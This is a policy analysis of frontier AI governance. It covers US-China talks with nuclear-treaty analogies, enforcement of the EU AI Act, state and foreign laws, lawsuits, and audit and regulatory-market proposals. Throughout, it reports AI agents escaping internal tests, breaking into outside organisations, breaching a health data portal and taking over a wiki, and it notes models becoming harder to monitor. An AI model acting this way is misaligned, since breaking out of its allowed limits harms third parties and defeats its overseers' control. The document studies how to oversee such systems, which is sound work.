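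Secrecy matters even more for hacking. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) points out that cyber weapons get almost all their value from being secret, whereas explosives are no less useful after an inspector has counted them. A country that showed an inspector the software flaws its model had found would help the other side repair them. This makes hacking ability one of the worst subjects for inspection, although it is the danger that worries both governments most.

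### Lessons from nuclear arms control

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem when they tried to ban nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on the lessons for AI, describes their dispute over inspections in early 1963. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, because instruments abroad could mistake an underground explosion for a small earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three and regarded further visits as a cover for spying.

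The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Because underground tests were harder to detect from abroad, the treaty allowed them as long as the radioactive debris stayed within the testing country's borders. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in under two weeks, after years of failing to agree on a complete ban.

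The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which benefited everyone. But it did not stop the arms race, and both countries carried out more tests after it than before. Similarly, an AI agreement that covered public releases but not internal development could keep the most dangerous models away from criminals while the two governments went on building stronger ones for themselves.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think this pattern is general. They find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. Underground testing was a substitute for atmospheric testing. The United States and the Soviet Union renounced biological weapons in 1972, when both had nuclear weapons. The treaty provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union still secretly expanded its biological programme.

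The argument helps explain why the pledges on human control came first. A human commander is a ready substitute for software that launches missiles, so neither side gave up much. An AI model that finds software flaws, designs weapons and speeds up research has no obvious substitute, and a general limit on such models would require a sacrifice that great powers have not made before.

There are two reasons not to take this as a final answer. First, great powers have sometimes accepted intrusive inspection. Under a 1987 treaty that abolished their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, the Americans and Soviets each stationed inspectors outside a missile plant in the other's country for 13 years. Both still had missiles on submarines and aircraft, so the case fits the claim about substitutes, but it shows that rivals can agree to be watched. Second, an unsafe AI model, unlike a nuclear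 weapon in storage, might escape control and attack its owner's computers. If leaders came to believe that such a model threatened their own country, *G* would shrink and the deal would become easier to keep. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves say it is too soon to tell which kind of regime is most feasible for AI.

They think history best supports the option that combines non-proliferation (stopping a technology from spreading to more countries) with rules on its use. The model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 after Washington and Moscow had submitted identical drafts. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections to verify this. In return,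 the five promise to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

Nearly every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and far fewer have nuclear weapons today than many people feared in the 1960s. But the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes still have theirs, and India, which never signed, has long called the treaty discriminatory. An AI version would let the United States and China keep their most capable models and stop others from building similar ones. This would suit both countries, and neither would need to be inspected. But it would not address accidents inside American and Chinese companies, where most known accidents with frontier models have begun.

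### Shutting out everyone else

A deal between two countries can leave harm to other countries unaddressed. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, according to VOA, and a separate group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Neither Australia nor Germany is part of the US-China channel, so the September agreement gives them no right to a warning. Their voters cannot punish a bad decision in Washington or Beijing, so the arrangement is weak at the last of the five oversight tasks, answering for the result.

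The United States and China can't fully control the technology on their own. The Dutch company ASML makes equipment essential for manufacturing advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. The Dutch foreign minister opposes a US bill that would tighten limits on selling such equipment to China, and insists that export controls are his country's own decision, according to El Balad, an Egyptian news site. Washington would need Dutch consent to punish a Chinese breach of the agreement by cutting off this equipment.

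### Safety as a bargaining chip

Because the AI dialogue is part of trade talks, negotiators can exchange concessions on AI safety for concessions on trade. In September the two governments announced the AI channel alongside tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of American coal. Bessent and He handle both subjects. Beijing might offer a safety commitment in exchange for chips, or Washington might overlook a breach to protect farm exports.

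There is no public evidence that either government has done this. Linking the subjects can also be useful, since a country with a valuable trade deal to lose has a larger *L*. But a dispute over soya beans could then end cooperation on safety, and a commitment made in exchange for chips will probably last only as long as the supply continues.

### When relations sour

Relations were already worsening within two weeks of the Shenzhen meeting. On 1 December, China's Commerce Ministry said that American measures, including the new limits on remote computing, departed from the two leaders' consensus. On 4 December, its Foreign Ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain". Beijing has also proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained with sensitive data. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi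 signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

China has withdrawn from military communication in earlier crises, which gives some reason for concern about an AI channel. In August 2022 it cancelled several sets of military talks, including those on maritime safety, to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. The risk of a misunderstanding was unusually high both times, but Beijing apparently treated talking as a favour it could withhold. The maritime talks later resumed, and Triolo thinks an AI channel could stay useful in tense periods if each side trusts the other to protect sensitive information. The channel would have a better chance if technical staff ran it and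 used it every month for minor incidents, so that using it in a crisis was routine.

### Starting with two

Supporters of a two-country deal can accept most of these objections and still argue that it is the best way to begin. The 1963 treaty left out most governments at first but then opened to all of them, and more than 100 eventually joined. Negotiations among many countries give each one a chance to delay, and AI models improve in months. An agreement on incidents could start as soon as the two sides agreed on a threshold and named the people who would take calls from the other side.

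The case for a narrow agreement of that kind is strong. It would reduce the risk that an accident turns into a conflict, without requiring inspections or making either side give up its lead. A promise to keep the most dangerous hacking and biological abilities out of openly released models would be a sensible next step, because both governments fear criminals and terrorists. Bessent has said that future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of such abilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

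The history of nuclear test bans suggests that widening a deal would be harder. France and China refused to join the 1963 treaty, and China went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980. Negotiators took until 1996 to agree on a ban that covered underground tests, and it has never entered into force.

The two governments also disagree about whether to widen their agreement. China's Foreign Ministry calls the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI governance and wants the United Nations to have a central role. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, says the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

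## National and regional regulators

Any country can regulate AI companies by setting conditions for selling AI inside its borders, without waiting for the United States and China to agree. The EU has used this power most fully. Its AI Act became law in 2024, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces the parts that apply to general-purpose models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude.

### Which models the EU covers

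The Act has two tiers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A smaller group of these models carries "systemic risk" because their abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

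A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the higher threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is less capable than the amount of computing used would suggest, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold.

The rules apply to foreign companies that offer a model in the EU. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their models carry systemic risk. A business that adapts someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

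### What companies have to do

Every provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give a version of it to businesses that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The risks include chemical and biological weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), whereas Washington's June benchmark measures only hacking.

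The Act states these duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice drafted by independent experts gives the detail. The Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to show compliance, so a company that follows it can point to it when the AI Office asks how it manages risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the duties and persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

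The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral as signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list.

The AI Office can tighten the code by interpreting it. In July it told signatories that they could use "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. These clauses let a company cite the similar risks of rivals' models. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's own frameworks also allow this, so the AI Office has narrowed an exception that companies had written for themselves.

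### From a question to a recall

The AI Office normally begins with private talks about compliance, its "first tool of choice" according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If talks aren't enough, the Commission has four formal powers.

1. It can demand documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance, under Article 91 of the AI Act.
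2. It can test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, under Article 92. The company may have to provide access to the source code.
3. It can request that a company fix a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, under Article 93.
4. It can fine a company that breaks the rules, gives misleading answers, refuses access or ignores a requested measure, under Article 101.

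The company has rights at each stage. When the Commission requests access to a model, it must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons, whereas the Commerce Department gave Anthropic no specific reasons in its June letter. Before fining a company, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A further regulation, in force since 10 August, covers access to the case file, confidential information and time limits, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

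The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. The company in the earlier worked example skipped a safety test because running it would have left the company $150 million worse off. It would run the test if it thought skipping it carried more than a 25 percent chance of a $600 million fine. A $1 million fine, the most California can impose for one violation of SB 53, couldn't change its decision even if the fine were certain.

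Corrective orders may matter more than fines. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects them to outnumber large fines in the first year. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), he argues that having to stop using a system until someone proves it complies could hurt more than a single penalty.

### The AI Office's first four months

The prospect of enforcement may have helped the Commission before its powers took effect. OpenAI and Anthropic told it about their summer hacking incidents before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In Anthropic's case, three Claude models had broken into outside organisations during security tests, after a configuration mistake left the test environments connected to the internet.

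The AI Office gained its powers on 2 August and sent its first formal questions on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first questions to 29 August and describes two sets of requests. In one, the Office asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models already on the market. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published adequate summaries of their training data nor joined the informal talks.

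The AI Office then turned to the summer's break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November it followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

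The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, it is still assessing replies to its requests for information. It has announced no fines or recalls under these rules.

This is slow compared with the few hours Washington took to get two Anthropic models switched off. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. But the AI Office chose its own questions, which METR's investigators could not do in July, and it can fine a company for a misleading answer.

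### Does the law cover internal tests?

Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the AI Office has no authority over the break-ins. If they are right, the Act, the most detailed AI law in the world, has much the same gap as California's rules.

The Commission can reasonably reply that providers of systemic-risk models have to assess dangers that arise from developing a model as well as from selling it. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission also treats some internal uses as placing a model on the market, for example when a company needs the model to provide a service to others. The exemption would be weaker still if a company was testing a model it already sold in Europe.

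The Commission's guidelines on these points aren't binding. Only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, and a case could take years. Legislators could fix this sooner by stating that a provider's safety duties apply from the start of training, though they would have to protect small research projects that pose no comparable danger.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, days before enforcement began. The amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, delayed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys were delayed until August 2028. The official reasons were that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

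The amendment did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, and it gave the AI Office more power over products built on them. The office now has sole responsibility for systems a company builds on its own model, and for AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect companies and charge them up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The usual description of the Omnibus as a retreat therefore fits high-risk uses but not frontier AI.

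### How other governments regulate frontier AI

No other democracy gives a regulator as much power over frontier models as the EU does.

| Law | Main threshold for frontier duties | Maximum fine | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ training operations, or designation | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | $1 million per violation | None |
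| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ operations | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation |
| China's generative AI rules | Public services that could influence opinion | Depends on the law broken | Officials can refuse registration or suspend a service |

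California relies mostly on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state attorney general can sue those that don't. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. It also requires companies to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The companies write these summaries themselves, and no state inspector checks them.

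New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies. A permanent office with its own staff may matter more than the shorter deadline.

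South Korea's law took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models have to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry. But the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A company that neglects these duties is fined only if it also ignores an order to correct the problem, and a $20,000 fine is trivial for a frontier developer.

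China checks models before public launch. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The agency had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The accompanying technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers at least 90 percent of the time.

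This gives Chinese officials real power over what the public can use. But the tests focus on content, especially political content, so a model that is very good at hacking could still pass. The 2023 rules also exclude models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they would not have covered an internal test like OpenAI's. Developers have little chance of challenging a refusal in an independent court.

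Britain has expertise but no frontier AI law. In 2024, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. Chatham House observes that in government the party has instead concentrated on attracting American investment. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It is good at getting and judging information, but it can't compel a company to hand over a model or fix one.

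### The fight over state laws in the United States

President Trump and many technology companies want federal law to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. They argue that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies down. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In an executive order that December, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. The White House then asked Congress to legislate.

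An executive order can't repeal a state law. The administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress, and Congress hasn't passed one. The laws in California and New York therefore remain in force.

The November elections have made a simple ban on state laws less likely. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, helped partly by voters' worries about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The new members take their seats in January and will probably want substantial federal duties in return for overriding the states. Trump can veto a bill he considers too strict, so he and Congress may deadlock, which would leave the states in charge.

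States have a weaker claim to regulate frontier AI than to regulate local landlords, because a model built in San Francisco affects people everywhere, and Californian voters shouldn't decide the rules for all of them. But a sensible compromise would suspend each duty imposed by state law only when a federal agency is ready to enforce an equivalent one.

### Using courts instead

Where regulators lack power, California and some nonprofits have turned to the courts. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Four days earlier, nonprofits including Public Citizen had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, citing statements by the companies'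 own leaders about the danger to humanity, according to Claims Journal.

A lawsuit is an unusually powerful way to get information. In the stage called discovery, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Unlike METR's investigators, California's lawyers can ask about the missed warnings in May and ask a judge to punish a refusal to answer. If the case settles early, though, the public may see little of what they find.

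The nonprofits have a harder case. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices, which since 2004 has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by showing it diverted staff and money to deal with the problem. The nonprofits would still have to persuade a judge to stop an industry that elected legislators have chosen to allow. A judge could more easily order a specific safeguard, such as monitoring all tests of hacking ability.

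Courts are a poor substitute for a regulator. They usually act after somebody has suffered harm, and a judge has no technical staff to check whether a company obeys an order. Two judges may set different standards. But the threat of damages can make a company consider harm that it would otherwise ignore.

Europe has made less use of this threat. In 2025, the Commission abandoned a proposed AI liability directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove their case. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Voss says the Commission has neglected the subject, and that other members of the European Parliament want to add liability rules to the AI Act.

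### Too little money and expertise

Regulators have far less money than the companies they oversee. Chatham House reports that the EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion for 2026. Britain gave its AI institute £100 million for its first two years, which Chatham House believes is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week.

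These comparisons exaggerate the problem, because most of the companies' money pays for chips and data centres, and an inspector doesn't need to build a model to examine one. The shortage of people is more serious. The AI Office's safety team of about 40 has to question several of the world's richest companies at once, and it depends heavily on what those companies choose to tell it about training and test results.

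The Commission has recruited 60 outside experts to a scientific panel, which can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model and help evaluate it. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss of control and self-improving AI, according to the European Commission. The Commission is also building secure facilities where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In an open letter, three European research and campaign groups ask for more of this capacity, so that the EU can check companies' claims about computing and test results.

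A levy on developers could pay for the staff. Very large online platforms already pay one to the Commission under the Digital Services Act, but the law caps it at 0.05 percent of a company's net income. Under that formula, an AI company that loses money would pay nothing, however dangerous its models were. A levy based on turnover or computing power would work better, but it would solve the hiring problem only if the AI Office could offer salaries high enough to attract people from the laboratories.

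### Lobbying and capture

A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it is supposed to oversee. Technology companies reportedly spent $175 million on lobbying the EU in 2025, over 50 percent more than four years earlier, according to Chatham House. France and Germany successfully pushed to weaken the AI Act's requirements for the models underlying AI products, because they feared their own companies would become less competitive.

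This is good evidence that industry interests shaped the law, but it doesn't show that companies have captured the AI Office. The office's strict reading of the marginal-risk clauses suggests they haven't. The risk of capture will probably grow, because officials regularly meet the same companies in private, need their cooperation and may later want jobs with them.

The AI Office also has conflicting goals, since it promotes European AI and polices the technology. The US Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted and regulated nuclear power, until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The EU could also move enforcement into a separate agency. That would take time now, when the AI Office has barely started, but it would be easier than reforming the office after industry had captured it.

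Outsiders can also make regulatory capture harder by complaining when a regulator does nothing. The AI Office has an anonymous channel for whistleblowers, and businesses that build on a model can report its provider. But the public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, so a hospital attacked by an escaped agent could not use it to accuse the agent's developer of breaking those rules. Letting victims use the tool for such complaints would be an easy improvement, as would publishing a summary of each compliance dialogue once it ends.

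### Pressure from abroad

The EU enforces its rules against mainly American companies while negotiating with Washington over trade and defence. Trump has accused it of using its technology laws to target US firms, and formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen the dispute. Chatham House thinks fear of an American backlash, together with industry pressure and worries about growth, has already shifted the EU's focus from safety towards competitiveness.

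It's hard to prove that this pressure caused any particular decision. The Omnibus delayed some rules, but there was a plausible administrative excuse for the delay, and the rules for frontier models didn't change. In July the Commission also fined Google a total of €890 million under a separate law on digital markets, despite the same threats. The better test will come if the AI Office finds a serious breach by an American laboratory and the Commission has to decide whether to punish the company.

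Fixed rules offer some protection. If the law required the AI Office to open proceedings after certain kinds of incident, the Commission could not quietly trade an investigation for lower tariffs. The separate agency that would reduce capture would also help, because its officials wouldn't be responsible for trade. Neither measure would remove the underlying weakness, Europe's dependence on American models, chips and military protection.

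### Rules that fall behind the technology

The Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in 2021, had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The final law relies on the amount of computing used to train a model as a sign of danger, but this measure is becoming less reliable.

A threshold based on training compute misses abilities that come from computing at the moment of use, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that did better on difficult problems when it had more computing time to answer them. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶-operation threshold in a Californian bill that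 the governor vetoed later that month.

The computing used to train a model is also getting harder to define. Developers use one model to write practice material for the next, and it isn't obvious whether the computing behind that material should count. It is also unclear how to treat a failed training run, or a model that keeps learning after release. If AI systems discover ways to train with less computing, a dangerous model could fall well below any threshold that legislators choose today. As computing gets cheaper, the same threshold will cover many ordinary models and distract inspectors from the dangerous ones.

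Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers instead of individual models. The rules would apply to any company that spent more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. They would cover the company's conduct as a whole, including how it protects valuable research secrets and whether it watches for employees who might sabotage its safety systems. Financial and insurance regulators already work this way, because banks and insurers invent new products faster than regulators can write rules for each one.

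This approach fits the July break-in much better than the EU's does. An inspector with authority over OpenAI as a company could have asked why its monitors were off during tests of hacking ability, without first showing that a particular model was on the market. SB 53 partly adopts this approach by combining a revenue threshold with a computing threshold. But a revenue threshold would miss a well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale, so spending is the better measure.

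A spending threshold could still miss a small company that copies a leading model cheaply or develops something dangerous with a new method. A regulator could cover such cases by keeping the EU's power to designate models based on their capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't want to abolish every rule about models. The best design probably uses company size to decide whom to inspect and measured capabilities to decide which safeguards to require.

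### Models beyond the border

The EU's strongest penalty is to remove a model from its market. That protects Europeans from a dangerous product, but not from an agent that escapes from a test in California. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki though no one in Germany had chosen to use them. A European recall would also leave the model running elsewhere, and European companies would lose a tool that might help them defend themselves.

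Chatham House adds that the "Brussels effect", in which other countries copy EU rules or companies adopt them worldwide, hasn't appeared in AI. Many governments have chosen lighter rules or closer relations with Washington or Beijing. Regulators also can't recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

Governments can influence companies abroad by attaching conditions to market access. European and American drug regulators already inspect medicine factories in other countries, and the owners let them in because they want to sell to patients in Europe and America. The EU could similarly require any company selling a frontier model in Europe to allow inspection of its internal tests and report serious incidents wherever they occur. A company that refused would lose its European customers.

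Governments could use public purchasing to add to the pressure without a new ban. In *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI*, Ramos, a former UNESCO official, says such purchasing accounts for about 13 percent of GDP in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Ramos proposes that governments use contracts to require safety tests before deployment and exclude companies that fail to meet the standard. Governments can do this quickly because the requirements apply only to their own purchases.

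Conditions like these work only on companies that want access to the market more than they dislike inspection. A laboratory that kept its best model for its own research would have less to lose by refusing, and a small country could impose little on any company. The EU, with 450 million people, can demand more, but it also wants early access to the models that find security flaws. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, is therefore seeking international rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations while the AI Office continues its investigation.

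## Outside auditors and licensed private inspectors

Governments that can't hire enough inspectors could leave much of the work to private organisations, as they already do with company accounts. For frontier AI, this could work in three main ways. A company can choose to hire an auditor, as the White House Accord's signatories have promised. A law can require every large developer to hire one, as Illinois will from 2028. Or a government can license several private inspectors, let them compete for the companies' business and judge them by results.

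These designs give the company different amounts of power over its inspector. A company that hires an auditor voluntarily can set the audit's scope and decline to renew the contract. A company that is legally required to have an auditor can usually still replace one it finds too strict. A licensed inspector may also depend on the company for fees, but the government can put a bad one out of business by taking away its licence.

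### What an AI audit examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for such audits. Miles Brundage used to work on policy at OpenAI and founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Several of his co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models or might sell audits, so they have a stake in the idea.

Under this plan, auditors would check whether a company's safety claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

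Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can still mislead people. A company's public chatbot may have strong safeguards while an internal research model has weaker ones and wider permissions. Staff may also loosen a filter soon after an audit. An audit of the products OpenAI sold in July would not have shown that the company's monitors were off during internal hacking tests. Auditors therefore need to look at how a company uses its computing hardware and makes decisions, as well as at its models.

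The plan has four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, some internal documents | Gaps between written policy and practice, anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, test logs, incident records, staff interviews | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
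| 3 | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware tests, unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they thought level 2 would be practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it, and that levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027. They think a deal between the United States and China might need level 4.

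Estimates of audit costs are very uncertain, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the Illinois law's $500 million revenue threshold. Access and trained people are much scarcer than money.

### Who can do the work now

Most outside evaluators can only send a model questions and study its answers, as a customer would. They rarely get more than a few weeks before a release, and sometimes they get only days. Companies have changed models during a test. They also often refuse to promise not to train on the evaluators' questions, and such training could make the same test useless next time.

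Companies have good reasons to restrict access. An auditor's laptop could become the easiest place to steal a model or a list of its weaknesses. But other industries have found ways to limit the risks of sharing secrets. Before a merger, for example, companies let a small "clean team" read a rival's confidential information and keep its members out of business decisions where they could exploit it. AI auditors could similarly work at the AI company's offices, on equipment the company monitors.

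Few organisations are qualified to audit frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, which often specialise in particular dangers, along with government testers in the United States and Britain. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI plans some pilot audits but is mainly a research institute, so it won't fill the gap itself.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

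In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings.

The auditor has a right to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the company's public safety documents. The company can forbid copying and require the auditor to read them at its offices. The lead auditor then signs a report on whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law and how well its internal controls work. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for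 a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

This improves on a voluntary audit because the company can't narrow the scope to exclude awkward subjects. The law covers the risks of using models internally, so an auditor could have asked about OpenAI's July tests. But the company still writes the safety framework that the auditor checks. If OpenAI had not committed in its framework to monitoring those tests, the auditor might have had no violation to report.

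Illinois also has no licence or register for auditors. *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, argues that the profession the law relies on doesn't exist yet. Accounting firms know how to check an organisation against written rules but lack experience with frontier models, while evaluation laboratories know the models but lack experience with that kind of checking. The article adds that many laboratories have research relationships with AI companies, and argues that the law forbids these. That probably goes too far, since the law forbids financial interests and a research partnership needn't involve one. It is less clear whether free use of a company's models, which METR accepted in July, counts as a financial interest.

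### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want private organisations to do much more than audit. They developed the idea of a regulatory market in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

In a regulatory market, the government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators, but can choose which and can switch. The private regulator writes the detailed rules, monitors its clients and penalises violations. It competes with other regulators on cost and efficiency, so it has a reason to invent better methods, including AI tools that do some of the monitoring. Private regulators aren't supposed to compete by offering less safety, because the government sets the required level and checks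 whether they meet it.

This would help with the shortage of public expertise. Officials would have to measure results, but wouldn't need to know the best way to inspect a model. Private regulators could also offer higher salaries than a government and work in several countries.

However, results are weak evidence of how well a regulator prevents rare disasters. Suppose, for illustration, that a strict regulator's clients have a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe each year and a lax regulator's clients have a 6 percent chance. After five years, the strict regulator has a 90 percent chance of a clean record (0.98⁵) and the lax one 73 percent (0.94⁵). A government that saw two clean records would learn almost nothing about which regulator was better, and it can't wait for a catastrophe to find out.

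Officials could instead count smaller failures, such as agents reaching the internet without permission. California's allegations against OpenAI suggest that such failures may be common enough to compare. But a company that expected to lose its certificate over these failures would have a reason to stop looking for them. Hadfield and Clark themselves don't expect regulatory markets to work in all circumstances.

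### Legal protection in exchange for inspection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version of this idea. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification of AI. A government commission would license several private bodies, each of which would publish its own safety standards. Developers could choose to join one, which would audit them every year and certify that they met a heightened standard of care, meaning that they took more precautions than the law would normally expect.

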